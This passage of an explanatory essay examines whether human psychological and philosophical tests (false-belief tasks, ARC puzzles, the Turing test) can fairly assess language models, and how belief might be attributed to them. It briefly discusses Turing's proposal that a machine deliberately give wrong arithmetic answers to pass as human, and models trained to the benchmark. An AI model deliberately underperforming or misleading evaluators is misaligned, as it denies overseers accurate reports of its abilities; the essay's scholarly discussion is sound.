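# Whether human tests of belief, knowledge and reasoning can fairly judge AI systems

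## The tests, the people they were built for, and how AI systems differ

Psychologists have standard tests of whether a person can follow what someone else believes and whether they can carry a pattern over from one case to another. Philosophers have standards for what counts as knowing something, though these are much disputed. Both groups developed these with humans in mind. In recent years, researchers have applied them to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to predict text, then usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The models often score well, but researchers disagree about what the scores mean, because the tests rely partly on facts about people that nobody ever had to state.

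The best-known test of whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken uses a story in which a girl puts a marble away and somebody moves it while she is out. The child has to predict where the girl will look for it. Four-year-olds who answer correctly have not read about the test, but a language model's training text probably contains the story, the correct answer, and decades of commentary on why it is correct. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report this criticism of the high scores that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, achieved on such tests. A right answer is therefore not good evidence that the model has the ability, though the model may still have it.

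### Tests of belief, knowledge and reasoning

The marble story is the Sally-Anne task, one of the false-belief tasks, which test whether the subject can predict what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. Psychologists use them to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to reason about them. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the design in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, gave it its familiar form with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne then moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it.

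The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. A child who has lost track of the story will get these control questions wrong, and a wrong answer about Sally is then not evidence that the child fails to understand false beliefs. In the 1985 study, all 61 children got the control questions right. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both, each time pointing to where the marble really was. In the second trial, the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket instead of the box, so that children who pointed at the box out of habit could be distinguished from those who pointed to the marble's real location.

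The test gives Sally a false belief because, if she had watched the move, a child could answer correctly just by reporting where the marble is. Psychologists therefore take a correct answer to show that the child distinguishes Sally's belief from their own knowledge. Leslie (1994), summing up numerous studies, says children do this by about age four. Even with children, researchers had to defend the test, since a child might fail simply because the task is hard. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where it will be in the picture. The story is about as difficult, but the answer does not depend on what anyone thinks.

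Philosophers require more than a true answer for knowledge. Somebody who correctly guesses the name of a capital city, for example, does not know it. Tests of knowledge are therefore less simple than they look, even though an exam question has a right answer.

Much of the argument about AI reasoning has centred on analogies and pattern puzzles. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a typical letter-string analogy, in which abc changes to abd and the solver has to make the analogous change to pqrs. Most people would say pqrt. To get there, the solver has to notice that the last letter moves one step along the alphabet, then apply that rule to letters that did not appear in the example. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) uses coloured grids instead. The solver sees a few pairs of grids,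 before and after some transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle the rule is roughly to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. ARC's creator, François Chollet, meant the puzzles to draw only on concepts he considers close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He held that this makes comparisons between people and AI systems fair.

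### How a language model works, and how its situation differs

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common system that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model's network represents each token as a list of numbers and revises those numbers layer by layer to reflect the surrounding text, so "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. During training, developers adjust the network until its predictions fit a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet. Then they train it further on examples of instructions, on people's ratings of its answers and, for the newer "reasoning" models, on working through problems before answering.

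A language model can write out its working before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. A single run of the network does a limited amount of processing, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical results showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in one run. Each further token brings another run, which can build on what the model has already written, much as pen and paper help a student with a sum she cannot do in her head. The same model can get a question wrong when it has to answer at once and right when it has room to write, so its score depends partly on how much working the tester allows.

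A model's situation differs from a human test-taker's in several other ways. A child watches the dolls, while a model usually gets a description of them. Many current models also accept images, which they convert into tokens, but researchers still commonly turn psychological tasks into text, and this can change the task. In the ARC experiments that Mitchell describes, each colour became a digit (0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red), and one model came up with a rule about the digits' numerical properties, which a person looking at colours could not have done. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a false-belief story that depends on a bag being transparent. Anyone who has handled a transparent bag knows that its owner can see what is inside, whereas a system that learned only from language has to infer this from what people have written.

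Mitchell distinguishes two kinds of prior exposure to test material. One is contamination, in which the test items themselves are in the training data. The other is what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model interpolates an answer from similar questions and answers. Removing exact copies of a test from the training data would prevent contamination but not approximate retrieval.

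Human exams also contain assumptions about human candidates. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems does not predict how it would do with larger numbers. Examiners also seldom ask the same question in several phrasings, because they have little reason to expect a candidate's answer to change. Language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, so a test that uses only one phrasing may overstate or understate a model's ability.

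The last difference is developmental history, which is harder to test for. Children come to understand false beliefs over years of living in a body among other people, and a model has no such history. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that psychologists identified the traits they test for in people, who are shaped by their bodies and social lives, so these traits may have no counterpart in a model. This argument is a reason to check whether a counterpart exists, but it does not settle the question.

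### What a score measures, and two ways of misreading it

Analogical reasoning is a construct, a trait or ability that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct and not something else. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that psychologists establish this for human tests by giving the test to a sample that represents the people it is for, then checking that the results are consistent and correspond to the trait. A language model does not belong to that population. Whether its scores relate to the construct in the same way as people's scores do is a statistical question, known as measurement invariance.

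AI researchers have often skipped the validation. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to compare models. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half of the articles' definitions of what they were measuring were contested. About 38% of the benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing sources. The review covers articles up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

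Even a valid test can mislead about an individual. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows it well but panics and fails. Because infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, Jean Piaget concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. As Mitchell recounts, many later researchers replied that the infants may understand this but be unable to remember the toy or coordinate the movements needed to reach it. On this account, remembering and reaching are auxiliary demands, things a task requires that are not part of the ability being tested.

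The cheat and the panicking student correspond to two mistakes people make about AI. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human abilities or traits to a system without sufficient evidence. People do this easily because a fluent answer sounds like it came from someone who understands. Anthropocentric bias is holding a system to human standards without justifying them, or ruling out abilities that work differently from ours. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this bias with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", and adds that faulting a model for missing a standard that people would also miss is an easily overlooked version of it.

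Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely to explain away language models' successes. They suspect the motive is a decent one, the wish to restrain hype. But the same logic applies to failures, so anyone who demands control experiments before accepting a pass should also demand them before accepting a fail.

### The uneven profile of AI systems in late 2026

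Human abilities tend to occur together. We expect somebody who can prove a very hard theorem to also be able to plan a modest research project and notice which of its results matter. Short tests are useful partly because of this expectation, but it is a poor guide to current AI systems.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had confirmed it.

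The same month, the research group Epoch AI published a trial of six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss which findings were important. The two strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but scored 17 points apart when Epoch graded their work by hand. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but a gap that size suggests that the index is a poor measure of ability at this kind of work. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had suggested that such mismatches can arise because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade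 and because developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, much as schools teach to an exam.

AI systems' weak spots also change as new models come out. Mollick (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models' unevenness is harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts. Many of the best-known experiments on belief and reasoning used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Their results show what those models did, and a failure from 2023 may well be gone by now, but the doubts they raised about method do not become outdated in the same way.

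### Three questions that are easy to confuse

*Does the system do the task?* This question is about performance, and sometimes it has a clear answer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct because every step checks, whatever happened inside Claude, though checking the steps doesn't show how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to Alpöge. Performance on the Sally-Anne task is harder to judge. One right answer to a famous story is weak evidence, so researchers need new stories, varied wording and control questions.

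*Does the score measure the same ability as it does in people?* Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, note that a person and a model can make identical choices through different processes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that treating a pass as a measurement assumes that the trait exists in the model at all and that it operates there as it does in humans. The Riemann proof does not settle this question. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read passed 250,000 pages, and that he gave it up as unreadable.

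A test score alone cannot settle whether a system has the mental state the test is named for, such as believing or knowing that Sally will look in the basket, because the answer depends partly on what belief and knowledge are. This question is separate from whether the system is conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that crediting a system with competence does not automatically imply that it has subjective experience. A model might reliably predict where Sally will look by a process that no child uses. Whether it then understands her mistake depends on whether understanding requires the process humans use, and philosophers disagree about that.

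## Arguments for and against judging a non-human mind by human standards

Philosophers argued about whether a machine must think as people do long before any machine could hold a conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Because the answers are typed, the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, so the machine isn't at a disadvantage for lacking a body.

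Turing recognized that his imitation game could be unfair to machines. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and it would lose the game. Similarly, a man who tried to pass for a computer would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, which would hardly prove that he cannot think. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if somebody does build a machine that plays the game well.

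This makes the game a one-way test, in which a pass counts in the machine's favour but a fail shows very little, since the machine may think in a way that does not produce human-like conversation. That is a sensible rule, but it leaves Turing with no way to recognise the unusual thinkers he had just described. The game also has the odd effect of rewarding a machine for hiding its skill at arithmetic. Turing answered the worry that perfect arithmetic would expose a machine by saying that one programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the answer to 34957 plus 70764 comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred.

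### French's seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Robert French (1990) agreed that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he thought the test was nearly useless. He explained why with a parable about a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight and get stuck, because pebbles move through the air, clouds stay up and penguins have feathers. They agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, whatever experiments they run. Soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, bats and hummingbirds.

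French argued that Turing's interrogator is in the same position, because she can ask what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". The interrogator could measure such reaction times in a sample of people the day before, give both candidates the same task, and pick as human whichever came closer to the average. She could also use invented words, which no machine could look up, and ask the candidates to rate from 0 to 10 "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expected people to find the first awful and the second rather cute.

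French argued that banning such questions would not help, because ordinary questions draw on the same associations. For example, no definition of leaves says whether dry leaves make a good hiding place, but anyone who played in them as a child can answer. He also imagined a person with eyes on their knees, who might be as clever as anyone else but would experience crawling and wearing long trousers differently. Enough questions would reveal that difference. French concluded that Turing had devised a test for "intelligence as practiced by a human being". Ten years later, in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he called the test too hard and too anthropocentric to be a reasonable test of machine intelligence in general.

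The evidence differs for French's two claims, that the test selects for human associations and that a machine could acquire those associations only by living something like a human life. An early challenge to the second claim came from PMI-IR, a program that counted how often words occurred together on 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* reported that the program failed even on simple questions of French's kind, because it didn't account for context or for how the concepts in a question were related. Language models also learn from text, but they use context much better.

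### What the recent Turing test results establish

The press reports that AI had passed the Turing test stem from experiments at the University of California San Diego. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then say which was the person. They ran 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, and first released these results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The 2026 paper adds a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. They instructed some of the models to play the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

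| Machine | Taken for the human, 5 minutes | Taken for the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. Interrogators were right 27% of the time when GPT-4.5 used a persona and 64% of the time when it didn't, both below Turing's 70%.

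So the models can imitate a person in a short conversation, and tripling the time did not change that. But the two GPT-4.5 rows in the table give a reason not to treat the score as a measure of intelligence. Both conditions used the same trained network, and changing only the instructions doubled the score. A paragraph about slang is unlikely to have doubled the model's ability to think.

Jones and Bergen defend the result against the charge that it depends on simple tricks. Every AI system needs some instructions, they say, and in this design the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it, which takes more than slang. This is a good defence of the claim that the models imitate people well. They also note that the version without a persona failed to work out how to behave, even though it was told that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator. In UC San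 Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen described this as a gap between the ability to appear human-like and the ability to figure out what that would take.

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. Interrogators who based their verdict on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most likely to be right. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, and that this idea may change quickly as people get used to machines.

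French was therefore right that the test measures resemblance to humans. His claim that only a human life could supply the right associations looks weaker. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective at identifying the machines, and Jones and Bergen think this is because the training text contains so many accounts of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. However, the interrogators were amateurs making conversation, and they did not compare reaction times or use ratings collected in advance. The experiment therefore does not rule out that the more patient interrogator French described would identify the machine.

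### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, wrote that human judges err in both directions. They may reject an intelligent machine because its style is "machinish", and they may credit a mindless one with intelligence, as ELIZA's inventor found when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. To avoid relying on judges, Block considered an improved version of Turing's idea that defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

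Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. The number of conversations two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so many strings of letters in that time. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and stores in the machine those in which the second party's replies all make sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine will always reply sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

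If Block is right about this machine, no amount of correct behaviour is by definition enough for intelligence, because it also matters how the system produces the behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. Michael Pelczar takes a more radical position in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that having beliefs and thoughts is entirely a matter of how outputs depend on inputs, whatever happens in between. He considers a computer that replaces somebody's brain, looks up each state of their sense organs in a vast set of spreadsheets, and sends the listed signals to their muscles. The body behaves exactly as before, but most philosophers who define the mind by its functional organisation would deny that this system has a mind.

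The dispute between Block and Pelczar matters less for testing real systems than it seems. They disagree about a system whose behaviour would be right on every possible input, which no test ever establishes. A test samples a few hundred inputs, and both philosophers can agree that a system might get those right and the next one wrong.

Block's argument does not justify dismissing language models as giant lookup tables, as people sometimes do, because the table he describes could not physically exist. Suppose the interrogator types only a hundred words in the hour, and that at each word there are just ten sensible ways to continue. The machine would need entries for 10^100 possible interrogations, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which half of its interrogators took for a person, has about 4 × 10^11 adjustable numbers, so it can have memorised many sentences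 but not the replies to every possible conversation. A model that copes with new questions must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This does not affect Block's conclusion about definitions, which only requires his machine to be possible in principle.

Block also allows that a being could be intelligent even if its mind worked very differently from ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but have quite different psychological mechanisms. He writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this difference that they are not intelligent. His argument excludes at least one kind of processing but leaves room for many others. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness", which he suggests may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits that he cannot say much more about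 it.

(Pelczar puts Block's recent views on the opposite side from machine minds, since Block now gives weight to the electrochemical signalling in brains. The remark that Pelczar quotes concerns sentience, and the 1981 argument does not depend on it.)

### Two biases against machines

In a paper on anthropocentric bias, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Millière and Rathkopf consider both how to interpret a machine's failures and how to interpret a success that it reaches in a non-human way.

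Millière and Rathkopf call the first bias auxiliary oversight, the assumption that failing a test of some ability always shows that a model lacks that ability. Psychologists who work with animals know this danger from the mirror test, in which a researcher puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal may fail because it doesn't recognise itself, or because it doesn't mind the mark. One might object that a language model has no motives or nerves to interfere with its performance, so this kind of explanation makes sense only for creatures like us. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the point applies to explanation in general. Any account of how a system does something picks out a few causes and assumes that the others won't interfere, but sometimes they do. They distinguish three ways in which this happens in language models.

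The most familiar reason a model might fail a test despite having the ability being tested is an auxiliary task demand, something the test requires besides that ability. If a researcher asks a model which of two sentences is better English, the model has to be sensitive to grammar and also report a judgement about it. Researchers can avoid the second demand by checking which sentence the model assigns the higher probability, and models often do better that way. Millière and Rathkopf require that an auxiliary demand actually lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability under test. A demand can also be trivial for a person but hard for a model, such as counting letters in a reordered alphabet that the person can see on the page.

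A model may also fail because it has too little computation available when it answers. The usual remedy is to let it write out a chain of thought, but one experimental model can instead repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. It was given a sentence to complete about somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to buy larger jars because the ____ "were too big". With no other change to the model or the question, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

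Their third source is interference between mechanisms. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude. Researchers have found similar interference inside small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic, where memorised answers still got in the way of a general method that had already formed.

Someone determined to defend a model can blame any failure on an auxiliary demand, and then no result would ever count against the model. The two conditions reduce this risk because they require the defender to show that removing the demand improves the score. Appeals to extra computation are harder to check. A program that tries every possible answer will solve many puzzles if it has long enough, but few people would call that skill at analogies. More time reveals an ability only if the program's method counts as using that ability. Competence is supposed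 to show under ideal conditions, but it is not obvious how much help those conditions may include.

Their second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a model's competence is genuine because it works differently from people, even when it performs as well or better. In their example, a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no human does it that way, whereas a model that has memorised a long list of sums cannot, because it fails on sums that are not on the list. They judge whether competence is genuine by how general and flexible the computation is.

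Generality fills in some of what Block left open. It excludes the list of sums and includes the Martians, but it does not quite exclude Block's own machine, because a complete table of conversations already covers every case. Excluding that machine requires looking at how it computes its answers as well as how many questions it can answer. In practice no complete table can exist, so a wide enough range of new problems will usually expose a system that has only memorised answers.

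A related bias is anthropofabulation, a term the philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced in 2013. As Millière and Rathkopf summarise it, someone with this bias defines psychological terms by the human case and also exaggerates how well humans perform. French's islanders make only the first mistake, since they describe their seagulls accurately. The second is easy to make when no people have taken the test. A critic may say that a model does not really reason because irrelevant details throw it off, without checking whether they throw people off too. Turing noticed this habit in those who were pleased that a machine must get certain questions wrong. He observed that we give too many wrong answers ourselves to be so pleased about it. The exaggeration is easy enough to correct by giving people the same test under the same conditions and using their actual scores.

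### The case for the human yardstick

There are also serious arguments for judging AI systems by human standards. Humans are the only undisputed example of a creature that thinks in language. Words such as "reasoning" and "belief" got their meaning from talk about people, and language models acquired their abilities from text that people wrote. It is unclear what else could serve as the standard. French's philosophers had good reason to keep seagulls as their standard for flight, since each looser definition they tried also included pebbles, clouds or kites. Similarly, if the human standard is dropped without a replacement, almost anything can be called reasoning.

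Millière and Rathkopf accept most of this. They agree that research has to begin with human abilities, and object only to treating those abilities as a requirement. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for such reference points, which are templates that guide what researchers look for at the start without fixing what they must find. For example, an islander might need to start by studying seagulls to discover that their wings produce lift. She could then define flight without mentioning seagulls, and would have a principled reason to say that bats and jets fly while pebbles do not.

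If "reasoning" requires neurons by definition, then no silicon computer can reason, and no experiment could bear on the question. Anyone who wants to treat the question as empirical has to define reasoning by the procedure it follows, regardless of the material that carries it out.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the human case as a checklist, but it creates a problem. Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to revise their concepts as they learn how models work, perhaps until they have a new set of categories designed for machines. Along the way, the meaning of "reasoning" may change so much that "the model reasons" no longer means what it seemed to mean. A researcher who revises the concept should therefore be able to point to something the new version explains or predicts better, as the islander can with lift, because otherwise she has only made the standard easier to meet.

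### Different morals from the same premise

In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, Elena Callegari and Annika Simonsen (2026) also start from the observation that researchers cannot simply transfer human tests to models, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Linguists designed their traditional tests to probe linguistic competence, the knowledge of language that underlies what a person says. Callegari and Simonsen argue that models do not acquire language by the mechanisms people use and do not have competence in the human sense. In their view, researchers may test how well a model performs but should not use tests of human competence to draw conclusions about a model's competence. Leivada and colleagues (2024) had similarly warned against "unlicensed generalizations", in which a researcher uses performance on one task to predict a model's overall abilities.

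French used flight to show that a test based on one kind of flier is too narrow. Callegari and Simonsen use birds and aeroplanes, which fly by very different means, to show that similar results do not imply similar processes. Both points are correct, and Millière and Rathkopf would accept the second. But the analogy is awkward for anyone who wants to go further and deny models competence of any kind, because aeroplanes really do fly, even though they did not hatch or learn from their parents.

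Much of the disagreement is about what "competence" means. Callegari and Simonsen use the word as linguists do when they talk about people. Millière and Rathkopf use it for a computational capacity to meet a standard under good conditions, a definition they chose so that it would not presuppose a human knower. One can consistently say that a model lacks competence in the first sense but has it in the second.

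They also disagree about what researchers should do. Callegari and Simonsen would have them stop at performance, while Millière and Rathkopf want better-controlled experiments and studies of the models' mechanisms, so that conclusions about competence become justified. It is hard to stop at performance for long, because researchers who test a model on a hundred sentences want to know how it will do on others, and that requires some view about what produced the score. Callegari and Simonsen's argument is strong against giving a model a human test and assuming the result means what it would for a person, but it is a weaker reason to stop looking for whatever the model has instead of human competence.

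### The gaming problem

Models learn from human text, which makes them somewhat more likely to use human-like methods and so supports judging them by human standards. But this training also makes human-like answers more likely when the model has no human-like method or no corresponding state. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, though they raised it about sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain, and not about belief or reasoning.

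Someone who wants to know whether a crab feels pain can look for behaviour that pain would explain, such as guarding an injured leg. This behaviour is some evidence of pain because the crab cannot have learned it from descriptions of pain. A language model has learned from many such descriptions, so it can produce the words of a suffering person whether or not it feels anything. It can do this without trying to deceive anyone, because its developers trained it to produce text like ours, which contains the signs a tester would look for.

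The problem applies only partly to reasoning. Pain behaviour is a sign of something else, the feeling of pain, and a system could describe a toothache perfectly without having one. But if a system gives the right answer to any sum, including sums nobody has written down, there does not seem to be anything more to adding that it could be missing. It may still lack understanding or experience, but those are separate from whether it can add.

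An imitation of reasoning can fool a tester for a while. Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He needs no skill, and taking away one of the grandmasters would expose him. The equivalent test for a language model is a problem whose solution is not in the training text. A model that solves enough of these is not copying somebody else's answers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026, working with Claude, is an extreme case, because there was no earlier proof to copy. Gaming remains a worry for a famous item like the marble story, but the tester can write new items that are not too close to the old ones. New questions do not help in the same way with sentience, because a model that is good at producing human-like text can produce human-like answers to those as well.

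Belief falls somewhere between reasoning and pain. A system can predict well or badly where Sally will look, so judging that ability is much like judging reasoning. Whether the model itself believes that the marble is in the box is more like the question of whether it feels pain. People constantly write "I believe", "I'm fairly sure" and "I remember", so a model that produces these phrases gives little evidence of any state behind them. Turing suggested an oral examination to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, then asks further questions. A model that can only repeat where the marble is will soon struggle with questions about what follows from that, such as what Anne would find if she opened the box.

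## What it takes to believe or know something, and whether AI systems can meet the standard

A model that correctly predicts where Sally will look may have no belief of its own about where the marble is, just as a novelist's notebook can record what every character believes without believing anything. The KaBLE benchmark tests whether a model can distinguish what other people know from what they merely believe, and a model might do this without knowing anything itself.

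To philosophers, believing something means taking it to be true. People therefore believe ordinary things they seldom think about, such as that they have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out several accounts of what belief consists of. These mostly agree about ordinary adults but can lead to different conclusions about machines.

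### Three accounts of belief

Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism, the view that believing something means having a mental representation of it that plays the right role. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, thinks no more about it, and days later mentions it to their daughter during a video about molluscs. The stored representation explains the remark. To count as a belief, the representation must also be available for drawing conclusions and deciding what to do.

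Dispositionalists think that whether someone believes something depends on how they behave and would behave in other situations. Suppose an alien called Rudolfo comes to Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. But a belief doesn't lead to any particular behaviour on its own, since somebody who expects rain but likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. Many dispositionalists therefore mention other beliefs and desires when they describe what a believer is disposed to do, and they include private reactions such as feeling surprised. Eric Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among these reactions. On his view, a system that behaved and reasoned like a believer but had no conscious experiences would be a borderline case of belief.

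Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson explain belief from the standpoint of someone observing behavior. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food. Her actions form a pattern if we assume she believes a hurricane may be coming, and for Dennett, having that belief just is fitting such a pattern. He accepted that a sophisticated chess computer would also have beliefs if attributing them was a simple and fairly accurate way to predict its moves.

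Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when the same question comes up inside a travel story. A representationalist would examine the model's internal states to find out whether it has one stored fact that the story's wording fails to retrieve, or two unrelated associations, neither of which plays the role of a belief. A dispositionalist would say the model has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between belief and counts his account's ability to handle them as an advantage, though Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that his changes to dispositionalism do not succeed. An interpretationist would ask which attribution best predicts the answers, and a good candidate might be that the model believes the capital is Canberra but plays along with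 stories. If two attributions predicted the answers equally well, Dennett and Davidson would accept that there may be no fact about which is correct.

So changes in a model's answers are not enough to show that it has no beliefs. On any of these accounts, it matters how the answers change and whether something stable underlies them.

Some systems built around language models come closer to the textbook picture. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville, each with a written memory of what it has observed and what it wants. The software passes the important memories to a language model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited the other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes something when its memory contains a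 sentence stating it, because that sentence helps determine what the agent does. They conclude that every viable version of interpretationism, and of dispositionalism that does not require conscious experience, implies that these agents have beliefs. This conclusion does not automatically extend to a language model that answers a single question without such a memory or goals.

### Whether beliefs predict what models do

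Interpretationism implies that if a model has a belief, knowing that belief should help an observer predict the model's answers to differently worded questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on three kinds of problem: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

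Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The formula says that a model with a higher degree of belief must be more likely to say yes. The constants α and β can differ between questions, so one question may need a stronger belief than another before the model says yes, but the ordering of cases has to stay the same. A model whose answers depended mainly on wording would fit badly.

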